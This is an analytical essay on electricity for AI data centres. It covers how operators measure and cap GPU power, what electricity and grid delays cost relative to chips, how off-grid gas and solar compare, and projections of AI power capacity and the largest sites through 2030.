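U, which Smith and colleagues call utilisation, measures how busy the server is and differs from u in the campus formula. A GPU can register as fully busy while delivering only 40% of its peak speed. They assume a U of 80% for training. For inference, they expect about 20% in 2030, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours. Both values rest largely on conversations with industry experts. They set idle power at 20% of the rating, although some of those experts suggested that it could reach 50% at sites that need to respond quickly.

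If a busy server draws 78% of its rated power, the formula gives an average draw of 66% of rated power for training and 32% for inference. The example campus's 570,000 H100s would draw about 740 megawatts during a training run, including networking and an average PUE of 1.145. They would average about 630 megawatts over a year of training with gaps between runs, and about 300 megawatts over a year of inference. The campus would still do 1.9e27 FLOP in its 100 days, but it would use 1.8 terawatt-hours instead of 2.4.

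Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres draw, on average, around 50% of their grid connection capacity, because operators keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. Smith and colleagues note that this figure is poorly documented. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia's data-centre hub, reported 60%, and experts gave Epoch AI a range of 40% to 50%. The 649 terawatt-hours that Smith and colleagues project for US data centres in 2030 equals an average draw of 74 gigawatts, which would require 148 gigawatts of connection capacity at 50% use.

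These percentages cover data centres of all kinds, and a site built for training can use a larger share of its capacity. Newkirk and colleagues size such a site's power system by multiplying the highest measured server draw, 8.5 kilowatts, by a PUE that the site exceeds only 1% of the time, then adding 5% for safety. A site with 100,000 H100s then needs 131 megawatts of capacity. At their average of 7.3 kilowatts per server and a PUE of 1.145, it would draw about 104 megawatts, or 80% of that capacity.

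The next table shows what happens to the campus if a forecaster substitutes one quantity for another and keeps everything else the same.

| Reading of "1 gigawatt" | Power per H100 | H100s | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility capacity, with s at 0.4 | 1,750 W | 570,000 | 1.9e27 |
| All of it goes to the chips | 700 W | 1,430,000 | 4.8e27 |
| IT capacity, with cooling extra | 1,250 W | 800,000 | 2.7e27 |
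| Facility capacity, sized by measured peak draw | 1,310 W | 760,000 | 2.6e27 |
| Grid connection, half of it in use | 1,750 W | 290,000 | 9.7e26 |

The highest total is five times the lowest. Counting only the chips is the worst of these mistakes and the easiest to catch. Misuse of the last row is harder to catch. The row is right for a site that keeps half of its connection in reserve, but many forecasters apply the 50% to a campus whose announced capacity already excludes the reserve. If a site is sized by measured draw, taking off another 25% because servers draw less than their rating would count that reduction twice, since the 1,310 watts already reflects it.

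### Why training makes power swing

When a developer trains one model on thousands of chips, each chip processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others and waits for them before starting the next step. The chips compute and pause at nearly the same times, so their changes in power add up. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops to communicate. If every GPU on the example campus did this together, demand would drop by 320 megawatts and then rise again.

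The chips also stop together when a run starts or ends, when the software saves a copy of the model, and when something fails. Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and swings of this size make that difficult. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that a sudden step in demand can make generator shafts twist at their natural frequency, which may damage them. Latif and colleagues took readings only once a minute, too slowly to show these swings, so a steady average in their data is not evidence that the load was steady.

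Equipment inside the site has to handle peak power. Whether a circuit breaker trips depends on how long an overload lasts as well as how large it is. In Ardestani and colleagues' account, a panel feeding a group of racks may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within a minute at 40%. A main switchboard may trip within a minute at only 15%. A spike of a few milliseconds therefore won't trip the breakers, but half a minute of heavy load can, and a tripped switchboard would stop the whole training run. Designers have to allow for that load on the hottest day of the year, when cooling also needs the most power.

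### What operators can recover

Batteries and filters smooth the swings in power. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply in which capacitors and inductors absorb the fastest changes and batteries absorb the slower ones. A drop lasting milliseconds at the chips then reaches the grid as a ramp of 30 seconds or more. This makes the site easier to connect, but batteries of this kind can't supply a load that stays high for hours, so they do little to increase the number of chips the site can run.

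Meta used software instead. Whenever its GPUs pause, a background program runs pointless arithmetic on them, which can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the power swings from training on a cluster the size of the site and slowed training by less than 3%. The wasted electricity counts as IT power, so it makes the site's PUE look slightly better.

Power caps recover computing capacity. A chip near its top speed gains little from its last few watts, as the voltage formula for a single chip implies. For Meta's GPUs, simulations suggested that lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut power by 17% and performance by only 5%. The operator can spend the saving on more GPUs. The site's total throughput is

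T = P / g(p) × f(p)

where P is the site's IT power, p is the limit per GPU, f(p) is the performance of one GPU at that limit, and g(p) is the power that the site must set aside for it, including its share of processors and switches. Lowering p reduces g(p), so more GPUs fit. But the processors and switches need the same power as before, and below some limit each extra GPU adds less than the others lose. In Meta's simulations, total throughput rose by 9% at 1,000 watts but only 6% at 900.

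Meta chose a limit of 960 watts per GPU. This let it plan for 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000, each about 4% slower, for a gain of around 11% in total throughput. Network limits kept the actual number near 83,000. The chips themselves became 20% more efficient, so a forecaster who raised e by 20% and left s unchanged would overstate the gain.

Operators can also install more equipment than the site could power if everything peaked at once. With every component at its maximum, one of Meta's racks would draw 72 kilowatts, but Meta set aside only 49. Latif and colleagues make a similar case for their laboratory, which planned its racks for five servers at the rated 10.2 kilowatts, or 51 kilowatts in total. The measured maximum was 8.48 kilowatts per server, so six servers would fit within about the same total.

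Operators can't use all of a site's power capacity because racks differ and can't be spread evenly across switchboards. On Meta's site, this left 5% to 10% of the power unused. The average switchboard had about 160 kilowatts to spare, but 13% of them had less than 50. The fullest switchboards limit the whole training run because, in synchronised training, all the GPUs wait for the slowest. Raising the power limit only on switchboards with room to spare would therefore not speed up training.

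To use more of the spare capacity, Meta adjusts the limits while the site is running. Tests on the finished racks showed that it could raise the cap from 960 to 1,020 watts. A control program called Dimmer then monitors each switchboard and panel, averaging its power over seven seconds. When the load nears 97% of the equipment's capacity, Dimmer slightly lowers the cap on all the GPUs that equipment feeds, starting with those on less important jobs. If a server loses contact with Dimmer, it returns to a limit safe for the whole site. Operators could use similar controls to reduce demand when the grid is strained.

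Ardestani and colleagues attribute a 10% gain in throughput over running at 1,200 watts to the original cap, and about 2% each to the higher cap and Dimmer. With the same gains, the example campus's total would rise from 1.9e27 to 2.2e27 FLOP. Assuming these gains for H100s would be optimistic, since Meta's figures are for a newer chip with a much higher power limit.

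## Pricing power against chips and delay

Meta's power cap let it plan for 16% more GPUs, which would provide about 11% more throughput. This makes sense when power is scarce, but an operator with plenty of power has little reason to save it, because electricity costs much less than the chips that use it.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Ho and colleagues compare the price of an H100, about $30,000 in August 2023, with the cost of the electricity it uses. They assume that the chip stays useful for five years and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industrial customers paid that year. At 700 watts, the chip uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours over its life. That electricity costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

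This leaves out the rest of the site. At the 1,700 watts of facility power per H100 that Epoch AI allowed in 2024, the electricity costs about $7,400, or 25% of the chip's price. But that assumes all the equipment draws its rated power continuously for five years. The example campus would draw about 1,300 watts per H100 during a training run, and five years of electricity at that rate costs $5,700, or 19% of the price.

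Using 2026 prices, Epoch AI models a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power, filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average weighted towards the states where developers are building. With a PUE of 1.14 and an average draw of 71% of capacity, the site uses 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $590 million. That is 7% of the $8.5 billion a year it costs to own and run the site.

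Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the same site's cost at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. To compare up-front and yearly costs, it spreads each purchase over its useful life, with interest, so each dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year and each dollar spent on the building costs 13 cents. On these figures, the servers cost about $21 billion to buy, and five years of electricity would add about 14%. If the IT equipment lasted only three years, the site would cost about $13 billion a year and electricity's share would fall below 5%.

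### Paying for the power plants as well

A developer that cannot buy enough electricity might have to pay for new power plants. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the added cost by assuming that an H100 costs $30,000 and needs 1,700 watts, or about $17,000 per kilowatt. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide, which nobody has yet used at scale on gas plants. The plant adds roughly $1,500 to $4,000 per H100. Electricity for a 270-day training run adds another $2,000, at a high estimate of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. With the more expensive plant, the total added cost is $6,000, or 20% of the chip's price.

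That estimate includes the chip's electricity for only one training run but the full cost of its share of the plant. Over five years at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $12,700, and the total with the plant would reach 56% of the chip's price. If an ordinary gas plant supplied power at its running cost of 4.5 cents, the total would be 16% of the chip's price. So 20% is a reasonable estimate for ordinary gas power but much too low for gas with carbon capture.

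The equipment that supplies and distributes power is a modest part of a data centre's capital cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites an estimate from the research firm Bernstein of about 6% for generators and turbines, about 5% for transformers and about 4% for backup power supplies.

Epoch AI expected the 20% to reach 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient. Computation per dollar doubled every two years and computation per joule every three. After six years, a dollar would buy eight times as much computation, and each operation would use a quarter of the energy. A dollar's worth of chips would therefore need twice as much power.

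The forecast depends on the gap between the growth rates of energy efficiency and computation per dollar. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for leading AI GPUs, it keeps pace with computation per dollar and power's share of cost stays near 20%. The evidence since 2024 is mixed. When Epoch AI replaced H100 servers with GB200s in its site model, the yearly cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million. That 21% drop is about what the 2024 forecast implies for two years. But Epoch AI also made the modeled site ten times larger and changed other prices, so cheaper computing hardware may explain only part of the drop.

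### Cost per FLOP and the best speed for a chip

The cost of computation is the yearly cost of the equipment plus the yearly electricity bill, divided by the work done:

cost per FLOP = (K + p × E) / F

- K is the yearly capital cost in dollars.
- p is the price of electricity in dollars per kilowatt-hour.
- E is the energy used in a year, in kilowatt-hours.
- F is the number of FLOP done in a year.

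The example campus has about 570,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, they cost $17.1 billion, or $3.4 billion a year over five years. Running the campus at 1 gigawatt all year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $0.88 billion at 10 cents each. At 40% utilisation the campus does 7.1e27 FLOP a year, so a training run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $61 million in chips and electricity. Electricity accounts for a fifth of that. Buildings, networks and staff would add to the cost.

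Now suppose the operator lowers the chips' voltage and frequency by 20%, which cuts energy per operation by 29% after allowing for leakage. Assume, generously, that the rest of the site saves power in the same proportion. The electricity bill falls from $0.88 billion to $0.50 billion, but the campus does 20% less work with the same $3.4 billion of chips. The training run now costs $70 million. Running slower would save money only if electricity cost more than about 34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

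Once an operator owns its chips, running them slower saves money only if the electricity saved is worth more than the lost output. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of an H100 at $2.40, its rental price. Slowing the chip by 20% loses 48 cents of output an hour and saves about 7.5 cents of electricity. The rental price would have to fall below about 38 cents an hour for the slowdown to save money.

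The best speed therefore depends on a chip's age. The newest chips should run near full power because an hour of their time is worth the most. As better chips appear, the rental value of the old ones falls while their electricity costs the same, so the operator should slow the old ones first. Eventually an old chip will earn less than its electricity costs, and the operator should switch it off. For an H100 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would happen when the rental price fell to about 12 cents an hour.

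### What a scarce megawatt is worth

Slowing chips down becomes worthwhile when an operator can buy more chips but can't get more power. If the operator slowed the campus's H100s by 20%, it could run about a million of them within the same gigawatt and do 40% more computation. The extra chips would cost $2.6 billion a year, or about $91 million for each additional 1e26 FLOP. An operator that could build a second campus at the original cost of $61 million per 1e26 FLOP wouldn't buy them. But an operator limited to one gigawatt would profit from buying them, because 1e26 FLOP rents for about $170 million at $2.40 per H100-hour.

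Real gains are smaller because slowing the GPUs doesn't reduce the power used by other processors and network switches. If Meta's GPUs cost the same with or without the cap, its planned trade raised the GPU cost of each operation by about 5%. For a site with a fixed power supply, that increase is small compared with the 11% gain in output.

When power is the limit, revenue depends on output per watt. At the rental price, each megawatt of the campus earns about $12 million a year. Chips cost $3.4 million a year and electricity $0.9 million. Buildings, networks and staff cost perhaps another $2 million to $3 million, judging by Epoch AI's model. That leaves about $5 million a year, more than five times the electricity cost. This assumes the operator can rent out every chip for every hour at full price, so it is closer to a best case than an average.

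An efficient chip is also worth much more when power is scarce. A chip as fast as the H100 that needed a sixth less facility power would save about $1,300 of electricity over five years. If power were plentiful, that would be its only advantage, so a buyer should pay at most 4% more for it. On a site limited to 1 gigawatt, the operator could install 20% more of these chips than H100s and earn an extra $2.4 billion a year. It could then pay up to $42,500 per chip, a premium of 42%, and still do as well as with H100s. In practice the premium would be smaller, because rental prices fall as newer chips arrive.

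### The cost of delay

A chip without power still loses value, mainly because newer chips make it obsolete. At $17,000 of chips per kilowatt, the campus holds about $17 billion of H100s. Over a five-year life, they lose about $3.4 billion in value a year, while the electricity to run them costs about $0.9 billion a year. A month without power costs about as much as four months of electricity. If a more expensive supplier could deliver power a year sooner, the owner could pay an extra 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for five years and break even.

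With 2026 hardware, the gap is wider:

| | H100 campus | Epoch AI's 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 GW of facility power | 1 GW of IT power |
| Hardware | $17 billion of H100s | about $24 billion of GB200 servers and networks |
| Cost of a year's idleness | $3.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Electricity price per kWh | 10 cents | 8.34 cents |
| Yearly electricity bill | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion |

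The ratio of idle cost to electricity cost rises from about 4 to about 10. Part of the increase comes from differences in method, since Epoch AI includes interest, whole servers and networks in its model and assumes that the site draws less than its full capacity.

A developer that expects a delay can order its chips later to avoid paying for idle hardware, but it still loses the profit it would have made. At the rental price, the H100 campus would earn $12 billion a year and spend $4.3 billion on chips and electricity. The delay would therefore cost up to $7.7 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of buildings and staff, which is more than twice the loss from idle chips.

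### Comparing off-grid power

Newkirk and colleagues apply this reasoning to the choice of power source. They place their 131-megawatt site with 100,000 H100s at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Each site can connect to the grid or generate its own power, either from gas turbines with diesel backup or from solar panels and batteries. One version of the solar site uses inverters to convert the panels' direct current (DC) into the alternating current (AC) that most data centres distribute. The other distributes DC throughout, which avoids the inverters' cost and energy losses.

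For each location, the model simulates the site's power demand and supply hour by hour, using local weather. It then looks for the cheapest design that meets the full load in at least 99% of hours. It first calculates a levelised cost, which is the total cost over 27 years divided by the total energy delivered, with both discounted by 7% a year. It then adds $2.40 for every hour that each GPU waits for power to get a speed-adjusted cost.

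Before that adjustment, grid power is usually cheapest. Industrial customers in East Texas and Georgia pay less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, DC solar costs 27 cents and AC solar 33 cents. Across the country, DC solar costs an average of 9 cents, or 18%, less than AC solar.

The cost of solar power depends more on the worst run of cloudy days than on total sunshine, because the batteries have to last through it. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

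Power from gas gets cheaper as plants get larger, while the cost of solar hardly changes. Gas plants of 10 to 20 megawatts produce power for 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and larger ones approach grid prices. At a site in eastern Colorado, gas costs the same as DC solar at about 30 megawatts and less above that. A 1-gigawatt campus would be well above the size at which gas has the lower unadjusted cost at most locations.

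Waiting time changes the ranking:

| Power source | Assumed wait | Share of locations where it is cheapest | Share if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| Gas turbines | about 4 years | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |

The adjustment for delay is large enough to explain the change. Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for a year loses $2.1 billion in rent. Spreading that loss over the site's lifetime energy use, with discounting, adds roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for each year of delay. Grid power at 6 cents that arrives a year after solar therefore costs about as much as solar at 26 cents. This is why the grid is still cheaper overall in Georgia and East Texas, where a connection takes three years, but not in most places where it takes four or five.

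Newkirk and colleagues also calculate how much a GPU-hour has to be worth before DC solar beats the grid. The median across locations is $1.61, with values below $1 in the sunniest regions and above $4 in the cloudiest. The $2.40 they use is the full rental price, which suits a company that has already bought its chips. A company that can postpone buying its chips saves about 69 cents per GPU-hour in capital costs, so the delay costs it only $1.71. At that value, solar would beat the grid in just over half the locations.

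The waiting time for gas is an even more important assumption. Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. A site of that size could hold the 100,000 GPUs in the model, but the model assumes that gas takes about four years, or three in its fast case. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that companies can use rental turbines and spare capacity for now, but expect these to run out as construction continues. Their result therefore applies to a developer who has to order new turbines, and one who can rent them within months should choose gas at far more sites.

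The grid price leaves out new substations and lines that a large site may need, which makes the grid look too cheap. Other assumptions favour solar. Some of the DC equipment isn't yet on the market, and the model assumes that developers can find hundreds or thousands of acres for panels without delay. Designs based on typical weather also come out about 4.5% cheaper than designs based on actual years, because a typical year tends to leave out the worst cloudy spells.

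As a rough check, Epoch AI's 2024 construction costs are more than $8,000 per kilowatt of steady supply for solar with batteries and $900 for a gas plant without carbon capture. For a 1-gigawatt campus, solar would therefore cost at least $7 billion more to build, which is about two years' losses on idle H100s. Newkirk and colleagues have solar starting about two years before gas, so the avoided losses would roughly offset the extra construction cost, and solar would also save the cost of fuel.

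The value of computing time also determines how reliable the power supply needs to be. Raising the share of hours with full power from 90% to 99% recovers computing time worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which justifies the extra panels and batteries in all but one of the climate zones tested. Going from 99% to 99.9% recovers only about a tenth as much and isn't worth the cost at any location. A training site can therefore go without full power for about 88 hours a year.

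### When electricity prices would limit AI

For the H100 campus, the cost formula shows how high the price of electricity could go:

| Price per kWh | Electricity's share of cost | Cost of 1e26 FLOP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 11% | $55 million | about the grid price in Houston |
| 10 cents | 20% | $61 million | price used by Ho and colleagues |
| 27 cents | 41% | $82 million | DC solar in West Texas |
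| 39 cents | 50% | $97 million | electricity costs as much as the chips |
| 98 cents | 71% | $170 million | total cost equals rental value |

Computation powered by off-grid solar would cost about a third more than computation powered at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but still less than half its rental price. After paying for buildings and staff, an operator would stop making money when electricity reached around 70 cents per kilowatt-hour. This threshold depends heavily on the rental price. At $1 an hour, a new H100 would cover its costs only if electricity cost less than 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, before counting buildings and staff.

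Other customers are likely to object to rising prices long before AI companies stop buying. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. A 76% increase in the campus's rate, from 10 cents to 17.6 cents, would raise its cost per FLOP by about 16%. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report for Virginia's legislature which found that data-centre growth could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

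Some companies are offering to pay for their data centres' effects on the grid. According to Willison, in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover the price increases they cause. AI companies can afford such promises because electricity is a small part of their costs. But US regulators oversee what utilities charge, so Epoch AI doubts that AI developers could just outbid other customers for power. In a shortage, they may therefore have to wait for power while the official price stays at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

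Electricity prices would matter more if chips became much cheaper. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of powering specialised chips is approaching the cost of manufacturing them, before the seller's markup. If competition cut the price of an H100 to $6,000, electricity at 10 cents would make up more than half of the campus's cost per FLOP, and doubling the electricity price would raise that cost by 56%.

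In the long run, electricity sets a minimum price for computation, even if chips cost nothing. At the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips, one kilowatt-hour would power about 1e21 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP). At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy at most 1e22 FLOP, even with no losses outside the chips. At that rate, the electricity for a training run of 1e35 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion.

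## Estimating how much power will be available, and when

A developer willing to pay 30 cents per kilowatt-hour still has to wait for someone to deliver the power. A forecaster can estimate P for a future year by adding up running capacity, capacity under construction, and a heavily discounted amount for announced projects, then considering how much more buyers could get by paying for faster delivery. Running capacity and capacity under construction largely determine the estimate for the next two years, since a new site takes about that long to build. After 2028, the estimate depends mostly on the discount applied to announced projects and on guesses about how much buyers can speed up delivery by paying more.

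### What is running now

Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would require 30 gigawatts of power. It based this figure on the sales of five manufacturers and extrapolated part of the last quarter. It also assumed that every chip runs at full load, so a chip in a warehouse counts as much as one in use.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, measures the capacity of data centres instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, a summary of the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the world's data centres of all kinds have a capacity of 120 gigawatts. The agency expects another 120 by the end of the decade, with three-quarters of the increase for AI. It also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, and should reach about 50 when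 they are complete. The IEA's own *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports slower growth for such sites, which "more than tripled in capacity in the past 18 months", but the two counts may cover different sites and dates.

| Count | Gigawatts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 30 | Facility power at full load, worldwide |
| 93 large AI sites (Tom's Hardware, from the IEA) | 17 | Capacity of the largest sites only |
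| All data centres (Tom's Hardware, from the IEA) | 120 | Capacity, AI and everything else |
| US data centres in 2024 (Smith and colleagues) | 22 | Average draw, AI and everything else |

The counts are more consistent than they first appear. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average draw of 55 gigawatts, or 46% of the 120 gigawatts, which is close to the 50% that Smith and colleagues assume for American sites.

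A second method gives a similar estimate for AI alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the organisation's database covered about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. The sites in it have a facility power of 18 to 23 gigawatts, which suggests 40 to 50 gigawatts for AI worldwide. This estimate is rough, because the database's share of computing may differ from its share of power, but it is what one would expect if the 30 gigawatts had kept growing through 2026.

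### Projections for 2030

Adding the IEA's 90 gigawatts of new AI capacity to the 40 to 50 now running gives about 130 to 140 gigawatts worldwide in 2030. That requires growth of a little over 30% a year. If AI capacity instead doubled every year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity use.

Ostrovsky expects US AI data centres to demand about 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. Epoch AI's 2025 study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, which Human Progress quotes, found that the United States owned about three-quarters of the total. Three-quarters of 130 to 140 gigawatts is about 100, so the two projections agree if the American share stays the same.

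Smith and colleagues project that US data centres of all kinds will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030 (with a range of 521 to 843), up from 192 in 2024. The IEA projects 950 for the whole world. If both were right, electricity use by data centres outside the United States would hardly grow, which is implausible. Smith and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to assumptions about how many servers and accelerators manufacturers will ship. They assume that every custom AI chip designed by an American company ends up in the United States, which probably makes their total somewhat high.

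The range for energy is also wider than the range for capacity. One scenario reaches 782 terawatt-hours because servers running inference are busier and draw more power when idle, yet it needs the same buildings and grid connections as the central case.

The model is based on expected chip shipments and, by design, doesn't account for any shortage of grid power. The 649 terawatt-hours is therefore an estimate of what the chips would use, and it isn't evidence that American utilities will supply that much.

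### The largest single sites

Epoch AI finds that the IT power of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The size of the largest site matters because a developer may want to train a model in one place.

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
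| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 1,676 |
| March 2028 (projected) | New Carlisle | 1,925 |
| May 2028 (projected) | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 |

Epoch AI infers many of the individual entries from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

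If the record kept doubling every ten months from October 2026, it would double five more times by the end of 2030, to about 34 gigawatts of IT power, or 41 gigawatts with cooling and losses. New York State's peak demand is about 31 gigawatts. The largest American power plant generates about 7, so the site would need six plants of that size. A forecaster couldn't see this problem from the trend alone, because the past seven records were all small enough for an existing grid or a field of gas turbines to supply.

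Projects under construction fall short of the trend. On the trend, the largest site would have 3.8 gigawatts by May 2028, but the largest that Epoch AI has found will have 2.26. Growth from 1.04 to 2.26 gigawatts in 19 months means that the record doubles every 17 months. At that pace, it would reach about 8 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the 9 gigawatts that Epoch AI's 2025 study projected for the largest supercomputer that year.

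The slower pace may be too pessimistic, because a project that starts in early 2027 could still surpass the projects listed for late 2028. For the example campus, a cautious forecaster might set P at 1.2 gigawatts for late 2026, 2.7 for mid-2028 and 10 for the end of 2030, after adding a fifth to each IT figure for cooling and losses. The first two figures are based on actual construction sites, but the third is a guess.

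### Discounting announcements

Developers have announced far more capacity than they will build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 proposals since 2021 for campuses above 100 megawatts. Together they total 306 gigawatts, including 181 gigawatts proposed in 2025, twice the total for 2024. The largest, at Amarillo, Texas, would have 11 gigawatts, about a quarter of the power that the ten-month trend implies for a single site in 2030.

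Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, expects developers to build half of the proposed sites, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that 25% of the planned power, or about 77 gigawatts, will come into use. This is lower than its assumptions imply, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open below their planned capacity. If those smaller sites reached half of their planned capacity on average, the share would be about 37%.

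The record of older proposals supports discounting new ones heavily. Uptime Institute classes 51% of proposals from 2021 to 2024 as uncertain, delayed, stalled or cancelled, and only 12% had a first phase running. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from DRI, a research institute at New York University, reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts planned in the United States for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

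A discount of this size suits a list of press releases but would be too large for sites already under construction. OpenAI's Stargate programme illustrates both cases. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the programme's American sites would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, when only 0.3 gigawatts were operating. But the programme's first site, at Abilene in Texas, went from 211 megawatts of IT power in January 2026 to about 824 in November. Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only once construction has started and completion looks likely, so its projections already include most of the discount.

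Lists of planned projects also differ in what they exclude. A study described by HEC Paris, a business school, found about 113 gigawatts planned in the United States by 2035, while Uptime Institute counts 144 gigawatts for North America in 2025 proposals alone. A forecaster who applies 25% to the shorter list may be discounting for projects that its compilers had already excluded.

### What takes so long

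A data centre's walls and roof go up quickly. When satellite images show a completed roof, Epoch AI assumes the building will be operating 150 days later, unless the cooling or power equipment is missing. The power supply can take ten times that long.

A site needs a connection study before it can get grid power. Engineers at the utility or grid operator model how the new load would change the flows on nearby lines, and decide which lines and substations need upgrading. New power plants go through the same process. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median plant's wait for a connection has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. It argues that the country has enough energy but has difficulty connecting plants and data centres to the grid. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, adds that the studies assume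 everything on the network draws power at once, which makes the upgrades larger and more expensive than necessary.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting out a finished building | about 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Connecting a new power plant | median of 55 months | Works in Progress |
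| Connecting a data centre in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |
| Delivery of large transformers | 4 to 5 years, up from 24 to 30 months | NYU DRI |
| Gas plant, from equipment order to operation | about 5 years or more | CSIS |
| Solar or wind plant | 1 to 5 years | Tom's Hardware |
| Transmission works | 3 to 5 times as long as a solar or wind plant | Tom's Hardware |

Developers can do several of these steps at once, so the longest step sets the date, not the sum of them all. If the utility takes five years to study the site, a company that orders its transformers during the study loses no time waiting for them. Shortening any step other than the longest therefore gains nothing. The gas plant, for example, takes as little as a year to build, but manufacturers' order books were full past 2028.

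The length of a connection queue is a poor guide to future supply. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. In Texas, CSIS counted 384 gigawatts of gas, wind, solar and storage in the queue in January 2025, and considered many of the projects speculative.

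Delays from local opposition are harder to estimate. Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* cites Data Center Watch, which counted at least 36 American data centres that opponents blocked or stalled between May 2024 and June 2025. It also cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which attributed a 50% quarter-on-quarter fall in new projects at the end of 2025 to grid limits. That fall covers only one quarter, and it came at the end of a year in which proposals had doubled.

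### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power. About a third of the proposals from 2025 include some on-site generation, by Uptime Institute's count, and the seven largest AI campuses plan 45 gigawatts of it, mostly from natural gas. Tom's Hardware puts on-site projects planned or under construction in the United States at about 180 gigawatts. If that figure is right, it exceeds the capacity of all the world's data centres, and most of it will never be built. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* supports this doubt, reporting from satellite tracking that many on-site gas projects remain at an early stage.

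On-site plants don't need a connection study or a transmission line, but developers still have to wait for turbines. xAI avoided that wait at Memphis by renting gas generators that arrive by road, which CSIS says cost far more per unit of power than a large plant. Other developers have turned to jet engines, but Tom's Hardware reports that these are in short supply too, especially their turbine blades. There are enough small and second-hand machines to start some sites early, but nobody has shown that they could supply tens of gigawatts.

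An isolated plant also has to match sudden swings in a training run's power demand without a large grid to absorb them. The IEA lists this as one of the main technical difficulties.

Nuclear power will add little before 2030. By the IEA's latest count, data-centre operators had conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. CSIS does not expect significant output from such designs until the mid-2030s. Restarting closed reactors is quicker, but the three candidates that CSIS lists would together provide about 2.2 gigawatts.

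### Flexible demand

Utilities build enough power plants and lines to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, often on the hottest afternoons. Much of that equipment is partly idle for the rest of the year. A new data centre that draws power all year raises the peak, so the utility has to build more, but if the data centre cuts its use during peak hours, it can run on existing equipment.

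Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids would have room for 76 gigawatts of new data centres if those data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, as Ostrovsky reports. A data centre could make that cut by running at zero power for 22 hours a year, or at half power for 44 hours. The Council on Foreign Relations gives roughly 100 gigawatts for the same study, which probably reflects a somewhat deeper cut.

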